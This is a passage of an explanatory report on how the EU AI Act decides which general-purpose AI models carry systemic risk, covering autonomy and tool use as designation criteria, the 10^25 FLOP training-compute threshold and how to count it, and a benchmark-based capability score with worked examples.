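# Autonomy and tool use as tests of systemic risk for general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act

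## How the AI Act decides which models carry systemic risk

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages up to August 2028. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities. The Commission based its 2021 proposal on levels of risk. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, later added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as the large language models of OpenAI, Google and Mistral.

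That chapter sets apart a class of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Their providers, the companies that develop them and put them on the market, have safety duties that other providers do not. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which models belong in this class, working through its AI Office. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, and one of its recitals confirms that the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models. The main criterion at present is training compute. The Commission may also designate a model below the compute threshold, and it must then consider, among other things, the model's autonomy and its tools.

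### Models, systems and agents

According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which draw on recital 97 of the Act, a model is a component that becomes an AI system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. For example, a trained language model on a server becomes a system when someone adds a chat window, filters and a search tool to make a chatbot.

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition applies however the provider releases the model, but excludes models still in research, development or prototyping until they reach the market. The page defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as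 predictions, content or decisions, and that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", a word the definition of a model does not include.

In an answer on AI agents, the European Commission describes them as software that takes in information from its environment and acts on it, for example by calling a function. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and it usually counts as an AI system because it has an interface. The Act has no separate category for agents, so the rules for models apply to the model inside and the rules for systems apply to the agent as a whole.

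Suppose one company trains a model and a second company, which the Act calls a "downstream provider", gives it a browser, a command line and permission to send emails unsupervised. The second company chose which tools the model can access and how much autonomy it has, but the model's ability to use tools and act autonomously came from the first company's training. The Act applies the systemic-risk classification to the model and places the extra duties on the first company, which may know little about what the second has built. The problem is smaller when one company does both jobs, but the distinction between what a model is able to do and what it is permitted to do still matters for deciding what to measure.

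### What classification triggers

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a copy of the provision on an unofficial website, contains four extra duties for providers in the class. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, track and report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Until a harmonised European standard exists, providers can show compliance by following a code of practice, or by other means that satisfy the Commission. The Commission had not yet requested such a standard as of October 2026, according to the European Parliament.

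These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines only on 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). A fine can reach €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine a provider for refusing an information request (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

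The AI Office has started to use these powers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

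### High-impact capabilities and systemic risk

Two definitions in Article 3 set the legal test. Under one of them, a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the best general-purpose models known so far. This standard is relative, so it rises whenever a better model appears. The definition does not mention any particular ability, such as coding, biology or operating a browser.

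Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the model into the many products that other companies build on it. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity.

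The phrase "specific to" causes trouble. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, work through three ways to read it:

- The whole category of risk, such as support for cyberattacks, must be peculiar to the most advanced models. This would exclude a great deal, since older models can support cyberattacks too.
- The risk need only stem from abilities that advanced models have, even if weaker models share them. This would bring in hallucinations and large-scale discrimination.
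- The level of risk must be specific. A danger counts when its probability and severity, taken together, are significantly higher with advanced models than with less advanced ones.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open formulation, but they conclude that the Act as written supports the reading based on the level of risk. On that reading, autonomy could matter a good deal. Many models can draft a phishing email, but if only the most capable could carry out a whole intrusion without human help, the added danger would plausibly count as specific to them.

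Hacker and colleagues also criticize the relative yardstick. A model can drop out of the class when newer models overtake it, even though it is as dangerous as before and the same businesses still use it. When progress stalls, it becomes unclear which models are the most advanced. They propose separating the concept of systemic risk from the rule that decides which providers have Article 55 duties. That rule could then use compute, benchmark scores, release date or company size openly, as a policy choice about where to focus enforcement, without implying that models outside it are harmless.

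### Article 51 step by step

The European Commission's *Article 51* page describes two ways a general-purpose AI model can be classified as having systemic risk. Under Article 51(1)(a), a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators establish with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The provision does not list accepted tests or set a qualifying score.

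Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, without requiring a test, if the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. Lawmakers treated compute as a rough approximation of capability. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue under Article 52 that its model is an exception.

The other route, under Article 51(1)(b), is designation. The Commission may decide that a model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of point (a). It can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts that advises the AI Office. In either case it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. The words "or an impact" widen this route considerably, because a model less capable than frontier models might still qualify if its effects are large enough.

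Using autonomy as a test of systemic risk would mostly affect models below the compute threshold. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is already classified as carrying systemic risk unless its provider wins an exception, so evidence of autonomy adds little to its classification. A smaller model could still be classified this way if testing shows that it matches the most advanced models, which would meet point (a) without the presumption, or if the Commission designates it.

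### Whether high-impact capabilities are enough

Legal scholars disagree on whether high-impact capabilities alone place a model in the systemic-risk class. Article 51(1) classifies a model that meets "any of the following conditions", one of which is having high-impact capabilities, so on a literal reading they are enough. Hacker and colleagues acknowledge this reading but reject it because it would include every frontier model, even one whose near-perfect guardrails prevented it from causing systemic harm. In their view, a model must both have high-impact capabilities and present systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it.

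Other parts of the Act support both readings. Recital 111 says that a model with high-impact capabilities should count as presenting systemic risks, which favours the simpler reading. But Article 52(2) allows a provider to show that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk even though it meets the condition, which would make little sense if meeting the condition were the same as presenting systemic risk. The provisions fit together best if a model with high-impact capabilities is treated as presenting systemic risk by default and the provider has the burden of showing otherwise, though this is an interpretation and a court might read them differently. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act has not resolved the uncertainty around systemic risk but built it into the law, as a "flexible yet uncertain legal category".

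If the AI Act requires only capability, a sound test of autonomy might be enough to classify a model as carrying systemic risk, provided the result matched those of the best models. If the Commission must also show the risk itself, it would need to connect that autonomy to a serious harm that can spread through products built on the model.

### The criteria in Annex XIII

When the Commission considers designating a model, it must take seven criteria into account. In the copy of Annex XIII on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they are, in shortened form:

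- (a) the number of parameters, meaning the adjustable values inside the model;
- (b) the quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model processes);
- (c) the compute used for training, in floating-point operations or through stand-ins such as estimated cost, time or energy use;
- (d) the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each type;
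- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, considering how many tasks it can do without additional training, how well it adapts to new ones, its level of autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to;
- (f) whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the internal market, an impact that the law presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU can use it;
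- (g) the number of registered end-users.

The Annex does not weight its criteria or set a minimum score. Its one numerical rule, the threshold of 10,000 business users in point (f), creates a presumption only about reach, and the Commission must still decide whether the model should be classified as having systemic risk. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has published a report on reach, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025).

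Autonomy and tools appear in point (e) as part of the evaluation of capabilities, rather than in a lettered point of their own. An evaluator who follows the text would therefore treat autonomy as part of how capable the model is. A finding that a model works unaided for long stretches, or handles many tasks without further training, is evidence towards equivalent capabilities. Recital 111 is looser. It calls for an "overall assessment" and lists autonomy, scalability and tools alongside training data and user numbers, as if each were a separate factor. A recital can guide interpretation but does not override the operative text, so the structure of point (e) should prevail.

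The phrase "the tools it has access to" describes a particular product, while the rest of point (e) concerns what the model can do. Read literally, the phrase would make the same model look more capable in a product with a browser than in one without. It makes better sense as an instruction to evaluate the model with its tools connected. "Level of autonomy" is also ambiguous, since it could mean how autonomously the model can act or how autonomously it is allowed to act. Its placement among evaluations of capability suggests the first meaning.

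### "Can be decisive"

The European Commission has gone somewhat further than the Annex. In its answer on agents, it writes that a model's "level of autonomy or tool use" can be "decisive" in designation, citing Article 51(1)(b) and Annex XIII, point (e). In a separate set of questions and answers on general-purpose models, it gives "access to tools" as an example of a designation criterion, alongside capability evaluations, user numbers and scalability. The two criteria differ slightly, because tool use suggests something the model does, and perhaps how well it does it, while access to tools again depends on what someone has connected to the model.

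"Decisive" most plausibly means that autonomy could tip an otherwise close assessment. The Commission would still have to find capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of point (a), so autonomy cannot replace the legal test. An FAQ does not bind a court. In the same answer, the Commission calls its regulatory thinking on agents "only preliminary at this stage" and mentions a call for tenders that includes work on evaluating their safety and security. The answer also appears to predate the Digital Omnibus, since it gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for requirements on high-risk systems, which lawmakers have since postponed. The answer is good evidence that the Commission regards the route as open, but it is only weak evidence of how the Commission would use it.

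Autonomy also matters after a model is classified as carrying systemic risk. In its answer, the Commission cites passages on autonomous capabilities and agentic use in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, the voluntary code that providers can follow to meet their duties. Providers of these models therefore have to consider autonomy when they manage risk, even if it played no part in the classification.

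### Three proposals and the legal step each would need

People who want autonomy to "count" under the Act may mean any of three things. The Commission could weigh autonomy when it designates a model, autonomy could be an indicator that helps show high-impact capabilities, or it could trigger a presumption, as compute does.

The Commission can use autonomy as a factor without a change in the law. Point (e) of Annex XIII already covers it, and Article 52(4) lets the Commission designate a model by individual decision. Article 52(4) also empowers the Commission to specify and update the Annex XIII criteria through a delegated act, which is a measure that supplements or amends parts of a law under a power given by the legislature. The Commission could use such an act to say more about how to measure autonomy, for instance by describing the kind of task or the tools a test should include.

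Article 51(3) allows the Commission to adopt delegated acts that amend the thresholds in paragraphs 1 and 2 and "supplement benchmarks and indicators" as technology develops, when this is necessary to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art. The Commission could use this power to adopt a standard test of autonomous ability as one recognised way to show that a model matches the most advanced models. The test would apply under Article 51(1)(a), before any designation. A provider whose model met point (a) would itself have to notify the Commission, whereas the Commission initiates a designation.

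Both kinds of delegated act follow the procedure in Article 97, which the Digital Omnibus changed only to accommodate other powers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*, the Commission must first consult experts from every member state, then notify the Parliament and the Council. The act takes effect only if neither objects within three months, or sooner if both confirm that they will not object. Either can extend the period by another three months. The Commission does not need to follow these steps when it decides to designate a single model. Its power to adopt delegated acts runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal, and either can revoke the power at any time.

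A larger step would be a separate presumption based on autonomy. It could presume high-impact capabilities in any model that completes tasks above a certain length and difficulty without human help. The provider would then have to rebut the presumption, as it does today for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. It is uncertain whether a delegated act could create this rule. The European Commission reads Article 51(3) broadly, as allowing it to adjust the threshold, introduce additional thresholds, or do both. Recital 111 also supports supplementing the compute threshold with benchmarks and indicators. But Article 51(3) distinguishes between amending thresholds and supplementing benchmarks, and the only presumption in Article 51 rests on compute. The EU treaties also reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature, and a new ground for shifting the burden of proof onto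 providers is arguably an essential element. An amendment by the Parliament and the Council would be legally safer but slower. The Digital Omnibus, which is such an amendment, was proposed in 2025 and became law in July 2026.

Point (f) of Annex XIII already contains a presumption based on 10,000 business users, and the Commission could try to add a similar one to point (e) under Article 52(4). A model that passed a set autonomy test would then count as highly autonomous for designation, though the Commission would still have to judge the model as a whole. A presumption based on tool access would be harder to defend in any delegated act under Article 51(3), because the thresholds there are meant to identify high-impact capabilities, and a downstream company can connect a browser to a weak model as easily as to a strong one.

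## Counting training compute, the test now in force

The presumption in Article 51(2) depends on one number, the total floating-point operations used to train a model. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Providers can estimate the total with a short formula before training begins. Deciding which computation to count and how high to set the threshold is harder.

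### From parameters and tokens to operations

To train a language model, a computer passes text through it, compares its prediction for each token with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, put the cost of the prediction at about two operations per parameter for each token. Working back through the model to calculate the adjustments costs about twice as much. The total is therefore about six operations per parameter per token:

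C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain several worked examples. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. One example is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

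6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

This is about 130 times less than the systemic-risk threshold. It is even below 10^23 operations, the level above which the Commission normally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose. A small model can use more compute than a larger one if it trains on enough text. Another model in the guidelines has only 600 million parameters but trained on 36 trillion tokens, which brings it to 1.3 × 10^23 operations.

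A model with 100 billion active parameters and 17 trillion training tokens would land almost exactly on the threshold:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (17 × 10^12) ≈ 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP

The law would presume that this model has high-impact capabilities. If it were trained on 16 trillion tokens instead, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24 floating-point operations, and the presumption would not apply.

Erben and colleagues count only "active" parameters, meaning those that take part in processing a given token. This matters because many large models use a design called mixture of experts, which sends each token through only part of the network. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 100 billion at a time therefore takes about as much compute per token to train as an ordinary model with 100 billion. The Commission offers its version of the formula for "dense" models, in which every parameter is active.

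Providers can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the training time in seconds, the chips' peak speed, and the share of that speed actually achieved. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second. If 10,000 of them ran at 40 percent of peak, they would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. A cluster of 100,000, the size xAI reached in Memphis in July 2024, would need about three days.

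The two methods agree reasonably well. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues would require providers to report both estimates and apply the threshold to the geometric mean of the two. The European Commission lets providers choose any method, as long as they document it and believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may therefore have used slightly more than the threshold of 10^25.

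### What "cumulative" covers

The Act counts the cumulative compute used for training, which can include much more than one training run. As a general rule, the European Commission expects providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Its guidelines give examples of what providers may leave out.

| Activity | Does its compute count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other training that updates the model's parameters | Yes |
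| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible | Yes, including data the provider discards |
| Training other models whose parameters the provider merges into the final one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Research that helps only through the lessons staff learn from it | No |
| Training a parent model for distillation | No |
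| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training | No |

Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage, when a model learns its general abilities from a huge body of text. Synthetic data is training data that a model generated. If a provider generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed all 100 to select the ten.

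Generating training data can take far more computation than learning from it. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move, but only about 10^11 to train on each result. A count limited to parameter updates would have missed more than 99 percent of the computation. Developers now train language models in a similar way, by having them attempt problems and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. The formula 6 × P × D doesn't count the computation used for the attempts, so a provider has to add it separately.

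Experts have disagreed about how much to include. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommended counting only pre-training. They argued that fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total and that developers repeat it so often that measuring it each time would be impractical. But by early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 20 percent of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on later stages of training, according to a study by Erben and colleagues, including Heim.

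Erben and colleagues would count the compute used for later training, but not the compute used to generate synthetic data that can be reused for other models. They compare such data to a human-written text collection, which also has value beyond one model, and point out that an auditor can hardly tell which model produced the data. But they acknowledge that recital 111 expressly lists synthetic data generation. The Commission's rule is a compromise that counts the compute for private synthetic data but not for public synthetic data.

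The exclusion for distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger one, could matter a great deal. Suppose the larger model took 10^26 operations to train and the student took 10^24. The student falls well below the threshold, even though much of its ability comes from a model far above it. Its provider must count the compute used to generate any private training data with the larger model, but not the compute used to train that model.

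The count also continues after release, because the Commission treats all later development by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. A model can therefore cross the threshold while it is on the market. If another company modifies the model, a different rule applies, based on one third of the original compute.

### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute was the most suitable measure for a first selection of models, and Erben and colleagues largely repeated their reasons a year later. The most important reason is that compute correlates with capability. Researchers have found that a model's errors in predicting text shrink steadily as its training compute grows, in patterns called scaling laws. Erben and colleagues show this pattern in data on 231 language models. Models that predict text better also tend to do better on other tasks,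 although the relationship is less regular.

A provider also knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, because it must reserve the chips and prepare the data. The European Commission therefore expects an estimate before the main pre-training run begins, and a provider may have to notify it before training is complete. Tests of capability or autonomy cannot be run that early because they need a model to test, and the number of users is unknown until after release.

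Outsiders can partly check the compute figure a provider reports. Cloud companies know how many chips a customer rented and for how long. A regulator can compare a hardware-based estimate with a parameter-based one, or look into a model that performs much better than its reported compute would suggest. But comparing estimates would not expose a provider that falsified both consistently. Asking cloud companies would also be difficult. About 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues, so the Commission would need cooperation from other governments.

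Training with more compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares developers with small budgets. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that training with 10^25 operations costs about $7 million. But the price of an operation falls by a factor of about 1.35 each year, so more companies can afford to reach the threshold over time.

Heim and Koessler describe training compute as an "initial filter" that regulators can use to choose which models to examine. They think evaluations and risk assessments, not compute, should determine what a provider must do to make a model safe. They considered the AI Act mostly consistent with this approach.

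When a provider contests its classification, the European Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advises adding other information relevant to capability, including the model's "expected tool use". The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. It does not accept safety measures as a reason for an exemption, because in its view a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks that the provider must keep assessing. Hacker and colleagues, by contrast, hold that near-perfect guardrails could keep a frontier model out of the systemic-risk class.

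### Why compute predicts less than it used to

Scaling laws hold best among models built with similar methods. As developers find better training data and more efficient designs, they need less compute to reach the same capability. Erben and colleagues illustrate this with GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to solve 80 percent of them. Researchers have since raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45 to 68 percent with additional training that used only about 2 percent of its original compute. Small models still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects, so the gap between small and large models has narrowed more on this benchmark than in general.

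Reinforcement learning after pre-training has further weakened the link between training compute and capability. Later training used 20 percent of the compute for DeepSeek's R1 but improved the model's reasoning far more than that share would suggest. Erben and colleagues warn that this is a single example. If it is typical, an operation used for reinforcement learning can add much more capability than one used for pre-training, but the Act counts both equally.

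Capability also depends on the computation a model uses when it runs, which the training count leaves out. OpenAI's o1, for instance, works through a problem at length before it answers. Developers can also have a model produce many answers and select the best, or search through possible solutions. Erben and colleagues consider it reasonable to leave this computation out of a threshold for model developers, because downstream companies decide how much to use on each task. But those decisions can make two products built on the same model differ considerably in what they achieve. Agents widen the difference, since a scaffold can run a model in a loop for hours and give it tools, which can improve its results as much as a large increase in training compute would.

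Even where scaling laws hold, training compute predicts a model's average performance over many tasks better than its performance on any one of them. This is a particular weakness for judging autonomy, because a provider could train a model specifically for long computer tasks, and the total number of operations would be a poor guide to how well that training worked. Some capable agents already run on models that appear to have been trained with fewer than 10^25 operations.

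Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, object to the threshold on grounds of technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not favour one technical design over another without good reason. They argue that the Act's original rules for AI systems depended on what a system was for, whereas the compute threshold depends on how a developer built the model. They expect distillation, fine-tuning and specialised small models to make compute a poor guide to risk, and recommend that the AI Office reconsider compute's role. They also argue that agents shift much of the risk to choices made at deployment, which training compute cannot measure. Amazon and Microsoft, which both have a commercial interest in the rules, supported the project, though CERRE states that the views are the authors' own.

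The counting rules partly support this objection. When a provider merges several separately trained models, it must add up their compute even if the merged model is only slightly better than each of them. When it distils a large model into a small one, most of the compute behind the small model's abilities is not counted. Providers therefore have an incentive to choose distillation over merging for reasons unrelated to risk. A capability test would be more neutral, but the Commission would lose the early warning that compute gives it.

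### Whether to raise or lower the threshold

Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. If regulators want to cover every model above a certain level of capability, and developers reach that level with less compute each year, a fixed threshold will exclude more and more of these models. Reinforcement learning and computation at run time are also reasons to lower it when they let a model trained with less compute match one trained with more.

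The growth of training runs is a reason to raise the threshold. According to Erben and colleagues, the compute used for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At four-fold growth, the largest training runs become 64 times larger in three years. A threshold that once selected only a few of the most advanced models would then include many that are no longer near the frontier. Heim and Koessler add that regulators should raise the threshold if they learn that models just above it pose little risk. Cheaper computing also brings smaller companies within the threshold's scope, which makes oversight more burdensome for them and more expensive for the regulator.

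Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, as the European Commission confirms in its guidelines, so on that definition the threshold should rise as those models advance. The argument for lowering it is stronger if the aim is to control a particular danger, because, as Hacker and colleagues point out, a model is no less dangerous once newer models overtake it.

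Erben and colleagues would use the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and recommend raising it to 10^26. This recommendation is the experts' own and does not commit the Commission. They argue that the present level would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators can examine only a limited number thoroughly. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began.

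The study also proposes reviewing the threshold twice a year, based on how many models it captures, how much recent models have improved, and how much more efficient training has become. Another option in the study is to tie the threshold automatically to the frontier, for instance by setting it at one tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. The Commission would then not have to keep revising it, but providers could not plan around a changing threshold, and leading companies could influence it through what they disclose.

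The case for reviewing the threshold regularly is at least as strong as the case for raising it to 10^26. If training runs keep growing four- to five-fold a year, they will offset a tenfold increase in the threshold in about a year and a half. A figure that experts proposed in 2025 may need revision by the end of 2026.

Raising the EU's threshold tenfold, to 10^26 operations, would bring it into line with the two main US state laws, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act. California's law also counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, much as the EU's cumulative total does.

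With a higher threshold, more models would be covered only if the Commission designated them. The example with 100 billion active parameters would lose the presumption, and its provider would no longer have to notify the Commission. In the Commission's view, until a delegated act adds other indicators, only compute triggers this duty, apart from certain modifications of models already in the class. Erben and colleagues accept this consequence because they would rather have the Commission designate dangerous smaller models individually than lower the threshold and bring in hundreds of harmless ones. But the Commission would then have to find those models itself, using evidence such as tests of capability and autonomy.

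### The state of the review

It is hard to say how many models exceed 10^25, because providers rarely publish their training compute and outside researchers have to estimate it. Erben and colleagues' projections for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models. The research group Epoch AI keeps the best-known public database, but secondhand reports of its count conflict. The technology website Tech Jack Solutions (2026) gave 12 models for April 2026, while its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gave more than 30 a month later. The increase probably reflects different ways of counting more than new models, and neither figure is a sound basis for setting a threshold.

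Soon after the rules took shape, France and Germany began pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), a report by the news service MLex. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. Unlike the two governments, the experts may have cared more about whether the test selects the right models than about the burden on local developers.

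The European Commission acknowledges in its *General FAQ* that it must adjust the threshold when technological developments require it. In February 2026 a review of the compute threshold was among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which cites an internal note seen by MLex. Work on the criteria for systemic risk had lower priority in the same note. If the Commission has kept to that plan, a new compute figure is likely to come before any detailed rules on how autonomy and tools count towards designation.

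Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, even though tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. No proposal or adopted act changing the figure has come to light since then. The European Parliament says the Digital Omnibus responds to problems such as missing standards and unfinished national governance, which are separate from the compute threshold. The 10^25 threshold therefore appears to remain in force in December 2026. Because of the three-month objection period, a delegated act adopted this month would normally take effect in March 2027 at the earliest.

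## Testing general capability with benchmarks

Once a model exists, evaluators can test what it can do instead of inferring it from training compute. They usually use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with standard scoring. Article 51(1)(a) lets the Commission rely on benchmarks but does not name any. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) describes one method, which combines several benchmark results into one score and compares it with the score of a reference model. The study is one of six that the Joint Research Centre released together in October 2025. Like the study by Erben and colleagues in the same collection, it does not bind the Commission.

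### From four results to one score

The worked example in the study uses four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro consists of ten-option multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. GPQA-diamond contains science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 is the hardest part of a collection of mathematics problems, and HumanEval tests whether a model can write short programs.

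Hobbhahn and colleagues ran these tests on 33 models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so the benchmarks overlap in what they measure. Principal component analysis uses this overlap to summarise each model's scores in a single number that keeps as much of the information as possible. This number, called the first principal component, is the weighted sum of scores that differs most between models. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret it as general capability. The second component captures as much as possible of the remaining differences. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto had applied the method to language models in 2024 and found that the resulting measures of capability rise regularly with training compute.

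Because some benchmarks spread models out more than others, the method first puts the columns on a common scale. It subtracts each benchmark's average, m, from the model's result, x, and divides by a measure of how widely the results vary, s. It then multiplies by the benchmark's weight, w, and adds up the results:

Score = sum of w × (x − m) / s over all benchmarks

An average model in the table therefore scores zero. With the study's numbers filled in, and results written as fractions between 0 and 1, the formula becomes:

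Score = 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

A model that answered everything correctly would score 4.90. The four benchmarks have almost equal weights, between 23 and 26 percent each. GPQA-diamond gets the largest multiplier because the models' results varied least on it, so a ten-point lead there is more unusual than on the other three.

The study sets the line at 0.99, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Suppose a new model scores 0.45 on GPQA-diamond, 0.70 on MMLU-Pro, 0.50 on MATH-level-5 and 0.85 on HumanEval:

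3.27 × 0.45 + 2.60 × 0.70 + 2.30 × 0.50 + 1.98 × 0.85 − 5.25 ≈ 0.87

The model falls just below the line. Four more percentage points on GPQA-diamond would lift it to 1.01 and over the line.

### The choice of reference model

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 0.813 | 0.717 | 0.730 | 0.951 | 2.79 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.714 | 0.449 | 0.603 | 0.823 | 1.11 |
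| GPT-4o (the line) | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 0.697 | 0.419 | 0.556 | 0.866 | 0.94 |
| The invented model | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.732 | 0.359 | 0.452 | 0.829 | 0.52 |

Nine of the 33 models reach GPT-4o's score. If the Commission chose o1-preview as the reference instead, only two would reach its score. Hobbhahn and colleagues call their choice of GPT-4o arbitrary and leave the decision to the regulator because it involves questions of law, policy and risk. They add that by July 2025, OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference.

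The statistics matter much less than this choice. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a simplified version that scores a model by a weighted average of its benchmark results, with weights taken from the analysis or from the regulator's judgement. With equal weights, GPT-4o averages 0.638 and the invented model 0.625, and the same nine models reach the threshold. The simple average seems better for a legal test that companies must understand and courts may review.

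A model's benchmark score can be lower than its training compute would suggest. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times the compute that triggers the legal presumption, yet it scores well below GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-72B scores higher than Llama with less than a fifth as many parameters. The provider of a model like Llama could cite such a result when contesting its classification, since the Commission already asks for benchmark results in those cases.

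### How far to trust the numbers

Hobbhahn and colleagues present the formula as a proof of concept with many known failures. DeepSeek's R1 ranks near the bottom of their table because it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. The old Llama 2 13B model scores zero on three of the four tests. A smaller Llama 2 model beats GPT-4o on the mathematics problems, which is almost certainly an error. These results helped determine the formula's weights, so a regulator would have to repeat the tests properly before using any of the numbers.

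The first component accounts for 69 percent of the variation among the models, so the score leaves out nearly a third of it. Hobbhahn and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has fully established what the components mean, and that the results depend on the choice of models and benchmarks.

The paper found the ranking fairly stable. Removing any one benchmark left Kendall's tau, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, above 0.91, so fewer than one pair of models in twenty changed order. But a small change in score can move a model across a nearby legal threshold. Mistral Large scores 0.05 below GPT-4o, a gap that two more percentage points on GPQA-diamond would close. A regulator could treat scores near the threshold as a reason for further testing.

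### What the score leaves out

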